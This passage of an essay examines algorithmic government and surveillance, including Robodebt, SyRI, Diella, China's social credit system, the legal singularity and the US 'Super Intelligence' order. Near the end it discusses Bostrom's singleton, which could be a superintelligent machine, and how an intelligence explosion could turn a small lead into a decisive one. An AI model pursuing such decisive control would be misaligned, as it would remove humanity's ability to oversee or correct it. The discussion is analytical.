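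That is true of the form but not of most automated government, which relies on the authority of the bureaucracy that runs it. A benefits agency can make its software refuse an application, but to collect a debt it needs a law and, if the claimant will not pay, a court.

### Danaher's argument

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), asked what happens to the legitimacy of public decisions when governments rely on such systems. He says explicitly that he does not mean computers seizing power for their own ends. His argument is:

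1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher supports the first premise by rejecting the idea that only results matter. A court that tortured witnesses, for example, would not be legitimate even if its verdicts became more accurate. He also draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who argued that wise rulers would still owe everyone else reasons they could understand.

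To support the second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know the purpose of the system, but they can't find anything without its directions. He expects public decisions to become similarly hard to understand, because agencies and contractors keep their programs secret, it is often impossible to tell why a machine-learning system produced a result, and each new program depends on many others. He thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose, so that if a program selects someone for a tax audit, that person can examine the factors behind the choice.

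The first premise sets a standard that ordinary government often fails. Few people could explain the rules that determine their own pension, and most rely on experts. Danaher accepts this but regards it as a compromise to improve on. Even so, an algorithm should be compared with the office it replaces. A published formula can be easier to understand than an official's hunch, so the second premise holds for only some algorithms. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Danaher counts good outcomes towards legitimacy too, so a system that threatens legitimacy in one respect could still be worth having.

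He separates this worry about opacity from a more familiar one about hiddenness, which is that organisations collect people's data secretly or without consent. Such collection threatens privacy, whereas opacity threatens people's part in decisions. Either problem can occur without the other. A government could take an open census and feed the answers into a neural network that nobody understands, or it could read bank records in secret and then apply a published income limit. Privacy law might stop the secret reading without making the neural network any easier to understand.

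Danaher doubts that people should simply resist algorithms. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom overstretched officials miss, and careful design might make them less biased than the officials. He therefore considers ways of keeping people involved. European law gave people a right not to be subject to some important decisions made solely by automated processing, but a human reviewer cannot check a system that nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, the result is rule by experts. Drugs or implants that made people somewhat cleverer would not help with systems far beyond human understanding. Citizens could film officials, but a recording does not show how a program reached its decision.

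Personal AI assistants look more promising, but Danaher objects that citizens would lack the government's data and would have to trust whoever built the assistant. He adds that in chess, the strongest human players were not the best partners for computers, because they overruled the machine too often. He suggests combining a legal right of review with some form of enhancement, but doubts that the enhancement will arrive in time. Which remedy would work depends on why a system is hard to challenge, and the reasons vary widely among real systems.

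| System | Data in | Rule or score | Consequence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Yearly tax records and reported fortnightly income | Average income against reported income | Demand for repayment | Possible, but the claimant had to disprove the debt |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Up to 17 categories of official records | Secret risk model | Possible fraud investigation | Difficult, because people were unaware of the report |
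| Court list of defaulters, China | Court judgments | Failure to comply, under set conditions | No flights or high-speed trains | Request to the court |

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program spread a person's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government asked them to prove that the difference was not undeclared income, and demanded money if they did not.

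Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The program averages the year's earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it calculates an overpayment of A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the person receives a demand for A$6,500 despite owing nothing.

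Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about Robodebt's income averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The scheme, whose central calculation was a division, was not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

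Automation greatly increased the scale of the mistake. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 the program was sending about 20,000 letters a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a Royal Commission (a public inquiry) as finding "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people of them during the automated phase.

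People did intervene elsewhere, often to keep the scheme going. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman concluded that year that the scheme complied with the law, and it ran for more than two years after that.

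Claimants could also appeal to a tribunal. From 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each successful appeal therefore helped one claimant but did not change the rule, so the program went on sending the same demand to others.

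The government eventually conceded that it had no proper legal basis for these debts and withdrew A$1.763 billion of them (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). It also agreed to refund about A$751 million to 381,000 people (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021), an average of almost A$2,000 each. In June 2026, a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The published summary of that judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

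### SyRI and Diella

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication, or SyRI, to look for possible benefit and tax fraud. Under rules from 2014, agencies could combine records on work, housing, debts, education and other matters. A risk model flagged people who seemed worth investigating, and analysts checked the matches before sending reports to the agencies concerned. Agencies used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

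On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government would not disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to it, so the court could not check how the model worked or whether the system avoided self-learning methods, as the government claimed. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

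SyRI raised both of Danaher's concerns, but its opacity came from secrecy. Nobody outside the government could tell whether the model was too complex for people to understand or consisted of ten simple questions. SyRI also had human reviewers, which Robodebt lacked, but they were of little use to someone who did not know about the report. An AI assistant that could read a letter and check a sum would have exposed many false Robodebt demands, but it could not have helped a Rotterdam family examine SyRI's secret model.

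Albania went furthest in presenting rule by machine as a goal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's website, would become a minister and make public tenders free of corruption. However, the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Under Albania's constitution, only people eligible to sit in parliament can become ministers.

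Diella's mechanism is hard to set out in the same way as the others. At the announcement, Rama said that decisions about tenders would move to Diella step by step, but the government did not explain what data it would use, how it would score bids or how people would supervise it. If officials can choose the criteria and overrule the result, corruption may move to those officials. That December, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspicion does not show that anyone had manipulated Diella, but it does show why a program that applies its criteria correctly is not enough to prevent corruption.

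Robodebt could put people in debt even though it had no title or avatar, whereas Diella has a minister's title but little clear legal power of its own.

### China's social credit system

In *Can Algorithms Run Things Better Than Humans?*, Bailey (2019) wrote that by 2020 China's social credit system would give each of 1.4 billion citizens a three-digit score that AI would constantly update. Many journalists wrote something similar, but China has no such national score.

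China's social credit system is a loose collection of financial records, regulators' files on companies, blacklists for particular offences and local experiments. The best-known blacklist comes from the courts and names people who have not obeyed a judgment, for example by refusing to pay a debt they could afford. By mid-2019 it had stopped about 27 million attempts to buy air tickets. It does not need AI or a score, because a person is either on the list or not.

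Some Chinese cities scored their residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started people at 1,000 points and added or deducted points for their conduct. The central government later told cities not to punish people for low scores. The idea of a three-digit national score may come partly from Sesame Credit, a private scheme run by an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba, which rates its users from 350 to 950.

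The Chinese state's use of data can still do harm. In Xinjiang, police used a separate system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to flag people for investigation, sometimes because they had used an unusual amount of electricity. Someone who worries only about a national score would miss both that system and the courts' blacklist.

### Surveillance in 2026

For a long time, collecting data was much easier than examining it. Chicago had a network of about 32,000 police cameras when Bailey wrote. Even if one person could follow ten screens at once, watching every camera around the clock would take 9,600 eight-hour shifts a day. Software was already far cheaper than human viewers. Police in Orlando, Florida, paid Amazon $30.99 to process 30,989 images in a face recognition trial, about a tenth of a cent per image.

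The journalist James Ball (2026) argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that AI has removed this limit. He worked on the reporting of Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency. The agency had collected data on a huge scale, but the main success it could show was catching a single donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball says today's language models could combine such data and analyse them in real time.

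Ball opens with an imagined crackdown on American protesters. Federal agencies match anonymous social media accounts to data they have bought legally, and AI-run personas join private chat groups to learn where people will meet. He says all the technology in this scenario is already in widespread use. US police, for example, use networks of number-plate cameras from the company Flock. Ball links to a 404 Media report that officers used them to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis.

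Ball's wider conclusion, based on conversations with police, former intelligence agents and people in AI companies, among others, is that pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. The philosopher Seth Lazar tells him that liberal rights now survive through "the good fortune of incompetence". Ball's conclusion may be too strong, since tools that work separately do not always make a reliable system, but his account fits what each tool can do.

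Surveillance can also be powerful when the analysis is crude. Los Angeles police used a points system to decide whom to watch. The sociologist Sarah Brayne found that people gained points for factors such as a violent record, and one more each time an officer stopped them. A high total led to more stops, which raised the total further. Bailey reports that the only way out of this loop was to leave the city. The department has since dropped the programme.

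The sociologist Trent Bax (2025), in *Rise of the algopticon*, places such systems in a longer history. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a circular prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard in the central tower was watching, and so had to behave as though one always was. Rabih Jamil coined the word "algopticon" to describe Uber's control of its drivers. Bax uses it for surveillance in which algorithms track everyone, sort them into categories and act on predictions. People can now assume that someone is recording them, but they do not know how a system has classified them or what will happen as a result.

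This explains well why appeals fail, since people cannot contest a category they don't know they are in. But Bax applies the idea to film recommendations and supermarket loyalty cards as well as to bail decisions. The algorithms might be equally sophisticated, but a bad bail score does more harm than a bad film recommendation because a court can use it to keep someone in jail. Bax also says that certainty replaces uncertainty. Constant monitoring may be certain, but he notes that predictive policing produces false positives, so its predictions are still uncertain.

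### What greater intelligence would change

These systems are powerful because they have legal authority, reach many people and make decisions that are hard to appeal. The same division by 26 in a private spreadsheet would have harmed nobody. A far more intelligent program with no authority could only give advice, though people might follow it.

Greater intelligence could make decisions more accurate, which would matter most when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 are committing fraud, and a system flags 900 of them. The share of flagged people who are committing fraud depends heavily on how often the system also flags honest people.

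| Honest people wrongly flagged | Number wrongly flagged | Share of all flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 90% |

A better system could spare thousands of people a false accusation. But even a much more intelligent program would have sent the same Robodebt letters if it had followed the instruction to average incomes. Getting the debts right would have required payslips and officials who wanted the right answer. Accuracy also does not help people whom a law treats unjustly, and correctly identifying peaceful protesters makes a government that wants to arrest them more dangerous.

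More capable AI could make government decisions more or less opaque. An order to publish the model could have ended SyRI's secrecy, but citizens would learn almost nothing from a published large neural network. If governments used systems that reasoned in ways no person could follow, Danaher's second premise would become much harder to deny. A capable system might also explain its decisions in plain language, but the explanation might not match how it reached them. Agencies can avoid some of this problem by using AI to gather the facts and a published rule to decide the case. The claimant can then check the decision without understanding the AI, provided the agency discloses the facts it used.

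Automation may have its greatest effect on the number of officials a government needs. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, and a larger number of informants. Software that reads messages and listens to calls could do much of that work with far fewer people. It would have to be cheap and fairly reliable, but not superintelligent or even better than a good clerk.

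Fewer officials also means fewer people who can object. Having such people may not be enough, since senior officials knew of the legal doubts about Robodebt and the scheme went ahead. But in 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department to warn that the scheme was treating claimants unfairly. Her warning did not stop it, but she later gave evidence about it to the Royal Commission, which would have had one witness fewer if her job had been automated.

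## The word borrowed for law and surveillance

Some writers on law and surveillance use the word "singularity", although building systems such as Robodebt and SyRI did not require the idea. These writers often mean something other than runaway progress by machines. The most developed example is the legal singularity, a hypothesised state in which AI has removed almost all uncertainty about what the law requires.

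### Alarie's argument

Benjamin Alarie, a tax-law professor at the University of Toronto, proposed the term "legal singularity". He also co-founded Blue J, a company that began with software for predicting how courts would decide tax disputes. Alarie (2016), in *The Path of the Law*, starts from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1897 remark that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, quote the two trends that made Alarie think this future was arriving: "more data", because people will measure more of what happens in the world, and "better inference", because software will get better at finding patterns in the data.

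These trends matter to law because lawmakers face a trade-off between rules and standards. Drivers know a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, in advance, but it takes no account of fog. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, allows for fog, but drivers may learn what it required only when a court rules on their accident. Software that could reliably predict what speed a court would consider reasonable on a given road in given weather would remove the trade-off, because it could give drivers a definite limit beforehand. *Law in the Future*, which Alarie wrote with two colleagues, calls such tailored instructions "micro-directives".

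Alarie expected the change to take decades and used tax to illustrate it. Standards would give way to complex rules that people could query before acting, and the rules would cover more and more situations until they completely specified every area of law. He developed the idea with a colleague, Abdi Aidid, in their 2023 book *The Legal Singularity*. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better* defines the legal singularity by "the ongoing functional completeness of the law", meaning that practically any legal question would get an immediate and just answer.

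They want this because they see uncertainty as a source of injustice. "Uncertainty about facts and law drives litigation," Alarie says in the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*. *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou's (2026) critique of the book, summarises the rest of the argument, which is that uncertainty lets powerful people exploit gaps in the law, makes advice too expensive for most others, and makes results depend on wealth. Markou accepts that these harms are real.

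Better prediction could make legal answers immediate, but it would not by itself make them just, because a program that predicts judges perfectly is only as fair as the judges. The promise of just answers therefore needs a separate argument.

Aidid and Alarie base their case that the plan is feasible partly on their work on the economic substance doctrine, which lets US courts disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to save tax. Markou reports that their models predict these cases with over 90% accuracy. That is impressive if the cases were hard, as disputes that reach court often are, but less so if one side nearly always wins. If the government won 80% of the cases, a program that always predicted a government win would be right 80% of the time.

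### A courier's status

Under Alarie's proposal, software would learn from reported decisions to predict the outcomes of new cases, and in time it might decide them. Brownsword, in *Law 3.0*, explains the proposal using the distinction between employees and independent contractors. The law gives employees protections, such as compensation for unfair dismissal, that contractors usually lack.

A toy version shows how this could work. Suppose a program has learned from past judgments to score each worker on four facts. It adds 1.5 points if the company sets the hours and 1 point if the company supplies the equipment. It subtracts 2 points if the worker may send a substitute, and 1 point if the worker may take other clients. A standard formula then turns the score s into the probability that a court would find the worker to be an employee:

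probability = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The table applies it to a courier who drives the company's van at hours the company sets.

| Contract | Score | Predicted chance of being an employee |
|---|---|---|
| No substitutes, no other clients | 2.5 | 92% |
| Substitutes allowed | 0.5 | 62% |
| Substitutes and other clients allowed | −0.5 | 38% |

A courier who cannot afford a lawyer would benefit greatly from a free and reliable estimate of 92%. This is the most attractive part of Alarie's case, and it requires good predictions but does not require the law to be complete.

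But the company can use the program too. It can add both rights to the contract, expecting couriers to use them rarely, and lower the estimate from 92% to 38% without changing anyone's working day. Companies already pay close attention to such clauses. In 2017 Deliveroo gave British riders a new contract with a broad right to use substitutes, shortly before a hearing on whether it had to negotiate with their union. The union lost, mainly because the tribunal accepted that the right was genuine, and its final appeal failed in 2023.

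A supporter could reply that people have always changed their conduct in response to the law, and that developers can retrain the program when companies learn to game it. Developers could also base the program on how couriers actually work instead of what their contracts allow. This would help, though the company could test thousands of draft contracts overnight while the courier sees only one.

Reliable predictions would also reduce the number of new judgments, because the two sides usually settle when both know who would win. If courts used to decide 100 status cases a year and now decide ten, the program has a tenth as many new decisions to learn from, even as companies invent new ways of working. The trend towards "more data" could therefore reverse for the data Alarie's proposal needs most.

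Past decisions also contain mistakes. Suppose courts heard 100 cases about people who sewed clothes at home and wrongly classified 30 of the workers as contractors because judges did not think of sewing at home as a job. A program that reproduced all 100 decisions would score 100% for accuracy and repeat the 30 mistakes.

According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie answer that the courts already produce predictable injustices. They cite studies of the misclassification of cases in US federal courts, which they say particularly harms women and people of colour. They are right that critics should compare software with real judges instead of ideal ones. But if developers train the software on those judges' decisions, the same studies support the objection. A better reply is that software makes bias easier to detect. An auditor can change the worker's sex in the program's input and see whether the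 estimate changes, which nobody can do with a judge. Someone with authority over the program would still have to correct any bias the auditor found.

### Arguing about the law and changing it

In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers", a category between employees and independent contractors. The drivers had won at every earlier stage, so a program might well have predicted the result. But the court also told tribunals not to treat the written contract as their starting point, because the legislation is meant to protect people who have little say over their contracts. A correct prediction of the result would not have included that change in the law.

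Deakin and Markou distinguish two parts of legal reasoning, using terms partly borrowed from machine learning. In "backpropagation", appeals and repeated litigation correct earlier errors. In "forward-propagation", judges extend old concepts to new situations and may change the concepts in the process. They argue that machine learning can model only backpropagation. Their earlier essay *Ex Machina Lex* also uses the classification of work as its example and concludes that a functionally complete legal system is a "mirage".

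Markou supports the distinction with a point from the computer scientist Reuben Binns. A new precedent can overrule many old ones, while a new data point only adds to what a model has learned. If a program has learned from 1,000 old judgments, one new ruling is about 0.1% of its data, even if it makes half of them obsolete.

The claim that machines can only repeat the past describes the statistical models of the 2010s well. It has become much harder to defend because today's language models can read a new ruling and apply it immediately, and can suggest arguments that no court has heard.

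A stronger version of the objection concerns authority. The program predicts what a court would decide. If officials treated its answers as binding, there would be no independent decisions to compare them with, and "90% accurate" would no longer mean anything. The program would be making law, and people could reasonably ask who had authorised that.

Legislatures also change the law for reasons not found in past judgments. European Union countries had until 2 December 2026 to introduce a presumption that people who work through digital platforms are employees if the facts indicate that the platform controls them. The platform then has to prove otherwise. More data about old cases could help predict the effects of this change, but could not settle whether to make it. This counts against Alarie's expectation that the law, once completely specified, would stay more or less in equilibrium.

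The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argues that ambiguity in legal texts is useful because it lets people challenge an official's reading and requires a court to decide. According to Markou, she thinks legal certainty "thrives on the need to interpret, the ability to contest" and the resulting need to decide.

Aidid and Alarie count her among critics who appeal to an unquantifiable essence in law. They reply that such critics defend complexity for its own sake and treat ordinary people as bit-players, and that software would work from the same established rules and facts as lawyers do. The complaint about ordinary people has some force, since a right to contest decisions is of little use to a courier who cannot afford to go to court. The point about software is weaker, because lawsuits often arise when the rules or facts are not established. The parties may disagree, for example, about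 whether a right to send a substitute counts if nobody uses it.

Weber, in *Will the “Legal Singularity” Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, makes a different objection, based on the rule of law. As Markou explains it, Weber values predictability because it limits arbitrary power, and universality because general laws express a political connection between citizens. Weber thinks a legal singularity would undermine both. Aidid and Alarie reply that neither predictability nor universality exists in the form he imagines, because most people do not know what the law requires, and tax rules and standards of care already treat individuals differently.

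This shows that present law falls short of Weber's ideals, but not that tailored instructions would come closer. Drivers who all face the same speed limit can campaign together to change it. If each driver received a different limit every minute, they might never discover that the limits were consistently stricter in poor neighbourhoods.

Markou's own objection is that software moves discretion into choices about data, factors, thresholds and exceptions rather than removing it. The courier with a 62% chance of being an employee is classified as one if the threshold is 50%, and as a contractor if it is 70%. Someone has to choose the threshold, perhaps in a contract with a software supplier, and Markou thinks such arrangements are even less open to the public than courts. He also claims that the resulting system would no longer be law. That claim relies on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory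 of how legal systems reproduce themselves, but someone who rejects the theory can still want a say in setting the threshold.

### Surveillance under the same name

A program that judged couriers by their actual work would need a record of their hours, refusals and substitutions. The state or its suppliers would need similar records of most of life to answer every legal question about everyone in real time, so more complete law could require much more surveillance.

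Deakin and Markou link Alarie's legal singularity to Society 5.0, a Japanese government plan to connect people, things and systems so that AI can analyse the data and send the best results back into the physical world. The plan contains little about law, and they consider the legal singularity a "credible interpolation" of what law would look like in such a society. They also take the plan's reference to AI "exceeding the capabilities of humans" to imply artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. The phrase does not require that, since a program that adjusts 10,000 traffic lights at once exceeds human capabilities even if it can do nothing else.

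Other writers have applied the word "singularity" directly to surveillance and control. In his 2002 essay *The Panopticon Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross argued that surveillance equipment was getting cheaper with Moore's law, while the cost of employing secret policemen was not falling. He argued that a state could eventually enforce every law against everyone, including laws that people had forgotten. He called the machinery that would replace human conscience "a brilliant but merciless prosthesis".

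The statistician Cosma Shalizi applied the word to the industrial revolution. "The Singularity has happened", he wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), arguing that the period produced "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control", by which he meant markets and bureaucracies. He criticized science fiction that keeps placing such a transformation in the future.

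### A test for borrowed uses

Two questions help to separate arguments that depend on the singularity hypothesis from those that only borrow its vocabulary:

1. Does the text claim that progress is accelerating, that machines will improve machines, or that people will be unable to foresee the future?
2. Would its conclusion survive if the word were removed?

The second question is too easy unless the reader removes the hypothesis along with the word "singularity". I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not use the word, yet it depends on machines designing better machines. To remove the hypothesis, the reader can suppose that AI keeps improving at a steady, unremarkable pace, that people direct all the research, and that forecasters do about as well as they do now. If the text's conclusion still follows, it does not depend on the hypothesis.

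| Text | Relevant claim | Conclusion | Without the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarie | None needed; the change is gradual | AI will make law complete | Survives |
| *Law in the Future* | Technology improves exponentially | AI will change how people make and follow law | Survives, perhaps later |
| Stross | Surveillance gets exponentially cheaper | A state could enforce every law against everyone | Survives, perhaps later |
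| Shalizi | Rapid and unpredictable change in the past | Inhuman systems of control already exist | Survives |

Alarie's legal singularity is nearly the reverse of Vinge's singularity. Vinge used the word for a point beyond which people cannot predict what will happen, whereas Alarie uses it for a state in which they can predict almost everything a court would do. Alarie comes closest to Vinge when he says, in a remark quoted by Deakin and Markou, that the legal system would be "beyond the complete understanding of any person", but this is already true of a large country's tax law. Deakin and Markou also note that Alarie does not treat artificial general intelligence as necessary for the legal singularity.

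The mathematical comparison also fails. If a program wrongly predicts 10% of cases and developers halve the error rate every five years, the rate is 5% after five years and about 0.6% after twenty. It falls more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and nothing grows without limit.

The word "singularity" makes the result seem inevitable. Alarie writes that sceptics will be right until they are, "inevitably", proved wrong. Two improving trends do not justify that confidence, since a country could have excellent prediction software and still leave decisions to judges. Replacing "legal singularity" with "almost complete legal certainty" would not change his argument, and it would make it easier to ask whether such certainty is desirable.

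Stross's essay comes closer to the hypothesis because it relies on exponential progress in computing. But his conclusion requires only that surveillance eventually become cheap enough, which slower progress would delay but not prevent. Shalizi's criticism of markets and bureaucracies also doesn't depend on the word "singularity", though his joke about science fiction does.

A text can borrow the word "singularity" and still be right. Stross's warning about cheap enforcement has held up well, and a reader who dismissed it because of the word would have missed a real danger.

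### An official name for all AI

In September 2026, the US government adopted the name "Super Intelligence", a term related to "singularity". The White House order that introduced it, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), justifies the name by the abilities of the most advanced systems. In the passages that Giella quotes, the order says that these systems do far more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence, and refers to "rapidly advancing capabilities". President Trump gave a simpler justification on 4 December: "It's not artificial, it's super."

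The order's definition has no such threshold. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order borrows the definition of AI from an existing statute. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It therefore includes an email spam filter, which is far from superintelligence in the usual sense.

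On the first question of the test, the order claims rapid progress but not self-improving machines or an unforeseeable future. On the second, removing the name leaves the order with almost no effect, because its main instruction is to use a new name. Dickey also describes the immediate change as linguistic in *AI by any other name?*. Statutes stay unchanged, and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

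The change of name to "Super Intelligence" could have larger effects later. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, and says the president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu says Congress will reserve "SI" for advanced language models that have reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence.

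This dispute matters because some politicians want to regulate superintelligence in the older sense. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban it. If a ban used the word without defining it, opponents could point to the executive branch's definition and say that the law would prohibit spam filters. Congress could avoid this by defining the word itself, but it would then have to specify what a system must be able to do to count as superintelligent.

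## Arguments about power that depend on the hypothesis

Some arguments about who should hold power depend on rapid machine progress, though they differ in how rapid it has to be. For some, steady exponential growth is enough, such as AI capabilities doubling every six months for years. Others require the doubling time to shrink, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

### More automated rule, to keep up with new threats

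The sociologist James Hughes wants governments to automate far more of their work. Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Innovation creates threats at an accelerating pace, including climate change, bioterrorism and AI with a will of its own.
2. Town-hall meetings, journalists and demonstrations are too slow to deal with this, or to oversee the algorithms that governments already use.
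3. Algorithms can do the work of government faster, more cheaply and often more fairly.
4. Only a democracy enhanced by algorithms can therefore "secure our future".

Step 1 contains the growth assumption, and the word "only" in step 4 depends on it. Bioterrorism shows how the argument can work. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to compare orders with the genes of dangerous organisms. If 100 people could check this year's orders by hand and the number of orders doubled every year, in ten years the job would require about 100,000 people. That is a good reason to automate, and it depends only on exponential growth. Climate change is a worse example, because disagreement about who should pay has caused much of the delay in dealing with it, and faster data processing cannot settle that disagreement.

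Hughes insists that automated rule must remain democratic, which he says first requires that people be free to investigate, publish, associate and vote. He wants citizens to have software for monitoring governments and companies, such as an app that alerts people in Helsinki to relevant council decisions, and software for debating, organising and making decisions together. He also wants them to enhance their own minds, eventually by connecting their brains to computers.

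An intelligence explosion would make these conditions much harder to meet. If a public debate takes a month, AI capabilities that double every six months rise by 12% during it, while capabilities that double every week rise about 20-fold. With better software, people can learn about a proposal sooner, but they still need time to think about it. Hughes's argument therefore depends on the enhanced citizens, and Danaher, as noted earlier, doubts that enhancement will arrive in time. The case for democratic automation is strongest when progress overwhelms officials but voters can still follow it.

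Hughes rejects the alternative of an "AI sovereign" that would rule on people's behalf. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a superintelligence could work out what everyone would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then guide the world towards it. Hughes compares this to communist parties that claimed to know the workers' true interests better than the workers did. The comparison is apt because a citizen who disagreed with the machine could not show that it was wrong. Its answer would be about what a wiser version of that citizen would want.

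Many people say they would accept some government by AI. In 2019, IE University in Spain asked Europeans about letting AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25% were in favour. In 2021, it asked about reducing the number of national members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI with access to citizens' data, and 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support ranged from 66% in Spain to a minority in the UK, where 69% were against.

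The polls do not show that support doubled in two years, because the questions and the mix of countries were different. In the Netherlands, 43% supported the idea in 2019 and 56% opposed the 2021 version, which leaves at most 44% in favour. The polls also give little support to Hughes's argument, since neither question was about accelerating threats and some respondents may simply have disliked their politicians.

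### Bostrom's singleton

If dangerous technology spreads quickly, one response is to give a single authority the power to stop it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

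A singleton could solve problems that rival states cannot, such as arms races. The main danger is that everyone would depend on one system. When one country ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it and its neighbours can show that another system works better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it.

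Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. One of his reasons is a historical trend from small bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations. This argument does not depend on rapid progress, but the trend is less clear than it sounds. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 since 1945, mostly because empires and federations broke up into separate states.

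In his other main route to a singleton, one agency makes a breakthrough, gains a decisive lead and uses it to stop others from catching up. This route depends much more on how AI progresses, because the growth curve affects whether a small lead becomes decisive. Suppose a leader's AI takes six months to double in capability for the first time, and a rival follows the same path six months later. The table shows how many times more capable the leader's AI is than the rival's, using the three growth curves from the earlier discussion of self-improvement.

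| Time since the leader started | Each doubling takes 15% longer | Doublings take equal time | Each doubling takes 13% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3.5 years | 1.5 | 2 | 76 |

A six-month lead grows in importance only in the last column, where progress is faster than exponential. With exponential progress, the leader stays ahead by a factor of two, which might win it most of the market but would hardly let it disarm a nuclear power. Even a 76-fold lead might not be decisive if the rival could steal the model or already had enough missiles. Without an intelligence explosion, a singleton would probably have to come from treaties or conquest, and other countries would have more time to object.

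### The vulnerable world and universal monitoring

Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, made a separate case for stronger global powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons could have been one if people had been able to make them from household materials instead of scarce uranium or plutonium. The argument for monitoring is:

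1. People go on inventing things and cannot uninvent them.
2. They may eventually invent something that lets one person or a small group kill on an enormous scale.
3. Among billions of people, a few would use it.
4. Punishment after the event would come too late, so the authorities would have to prevent nearly every attempt, in every country.
5. A general ability to survive such inventions therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global governance.

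Bostrom illustrates step 5 with a "freedom tag", a necklace that has cameras and that everyone would have to wear. AI would examine the recordings in monitoring centres and alert the authorities to anything suspicious. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It makes a claim about what a general defence against black balls would require, but leaves open whether that defence would be worth its dangers.

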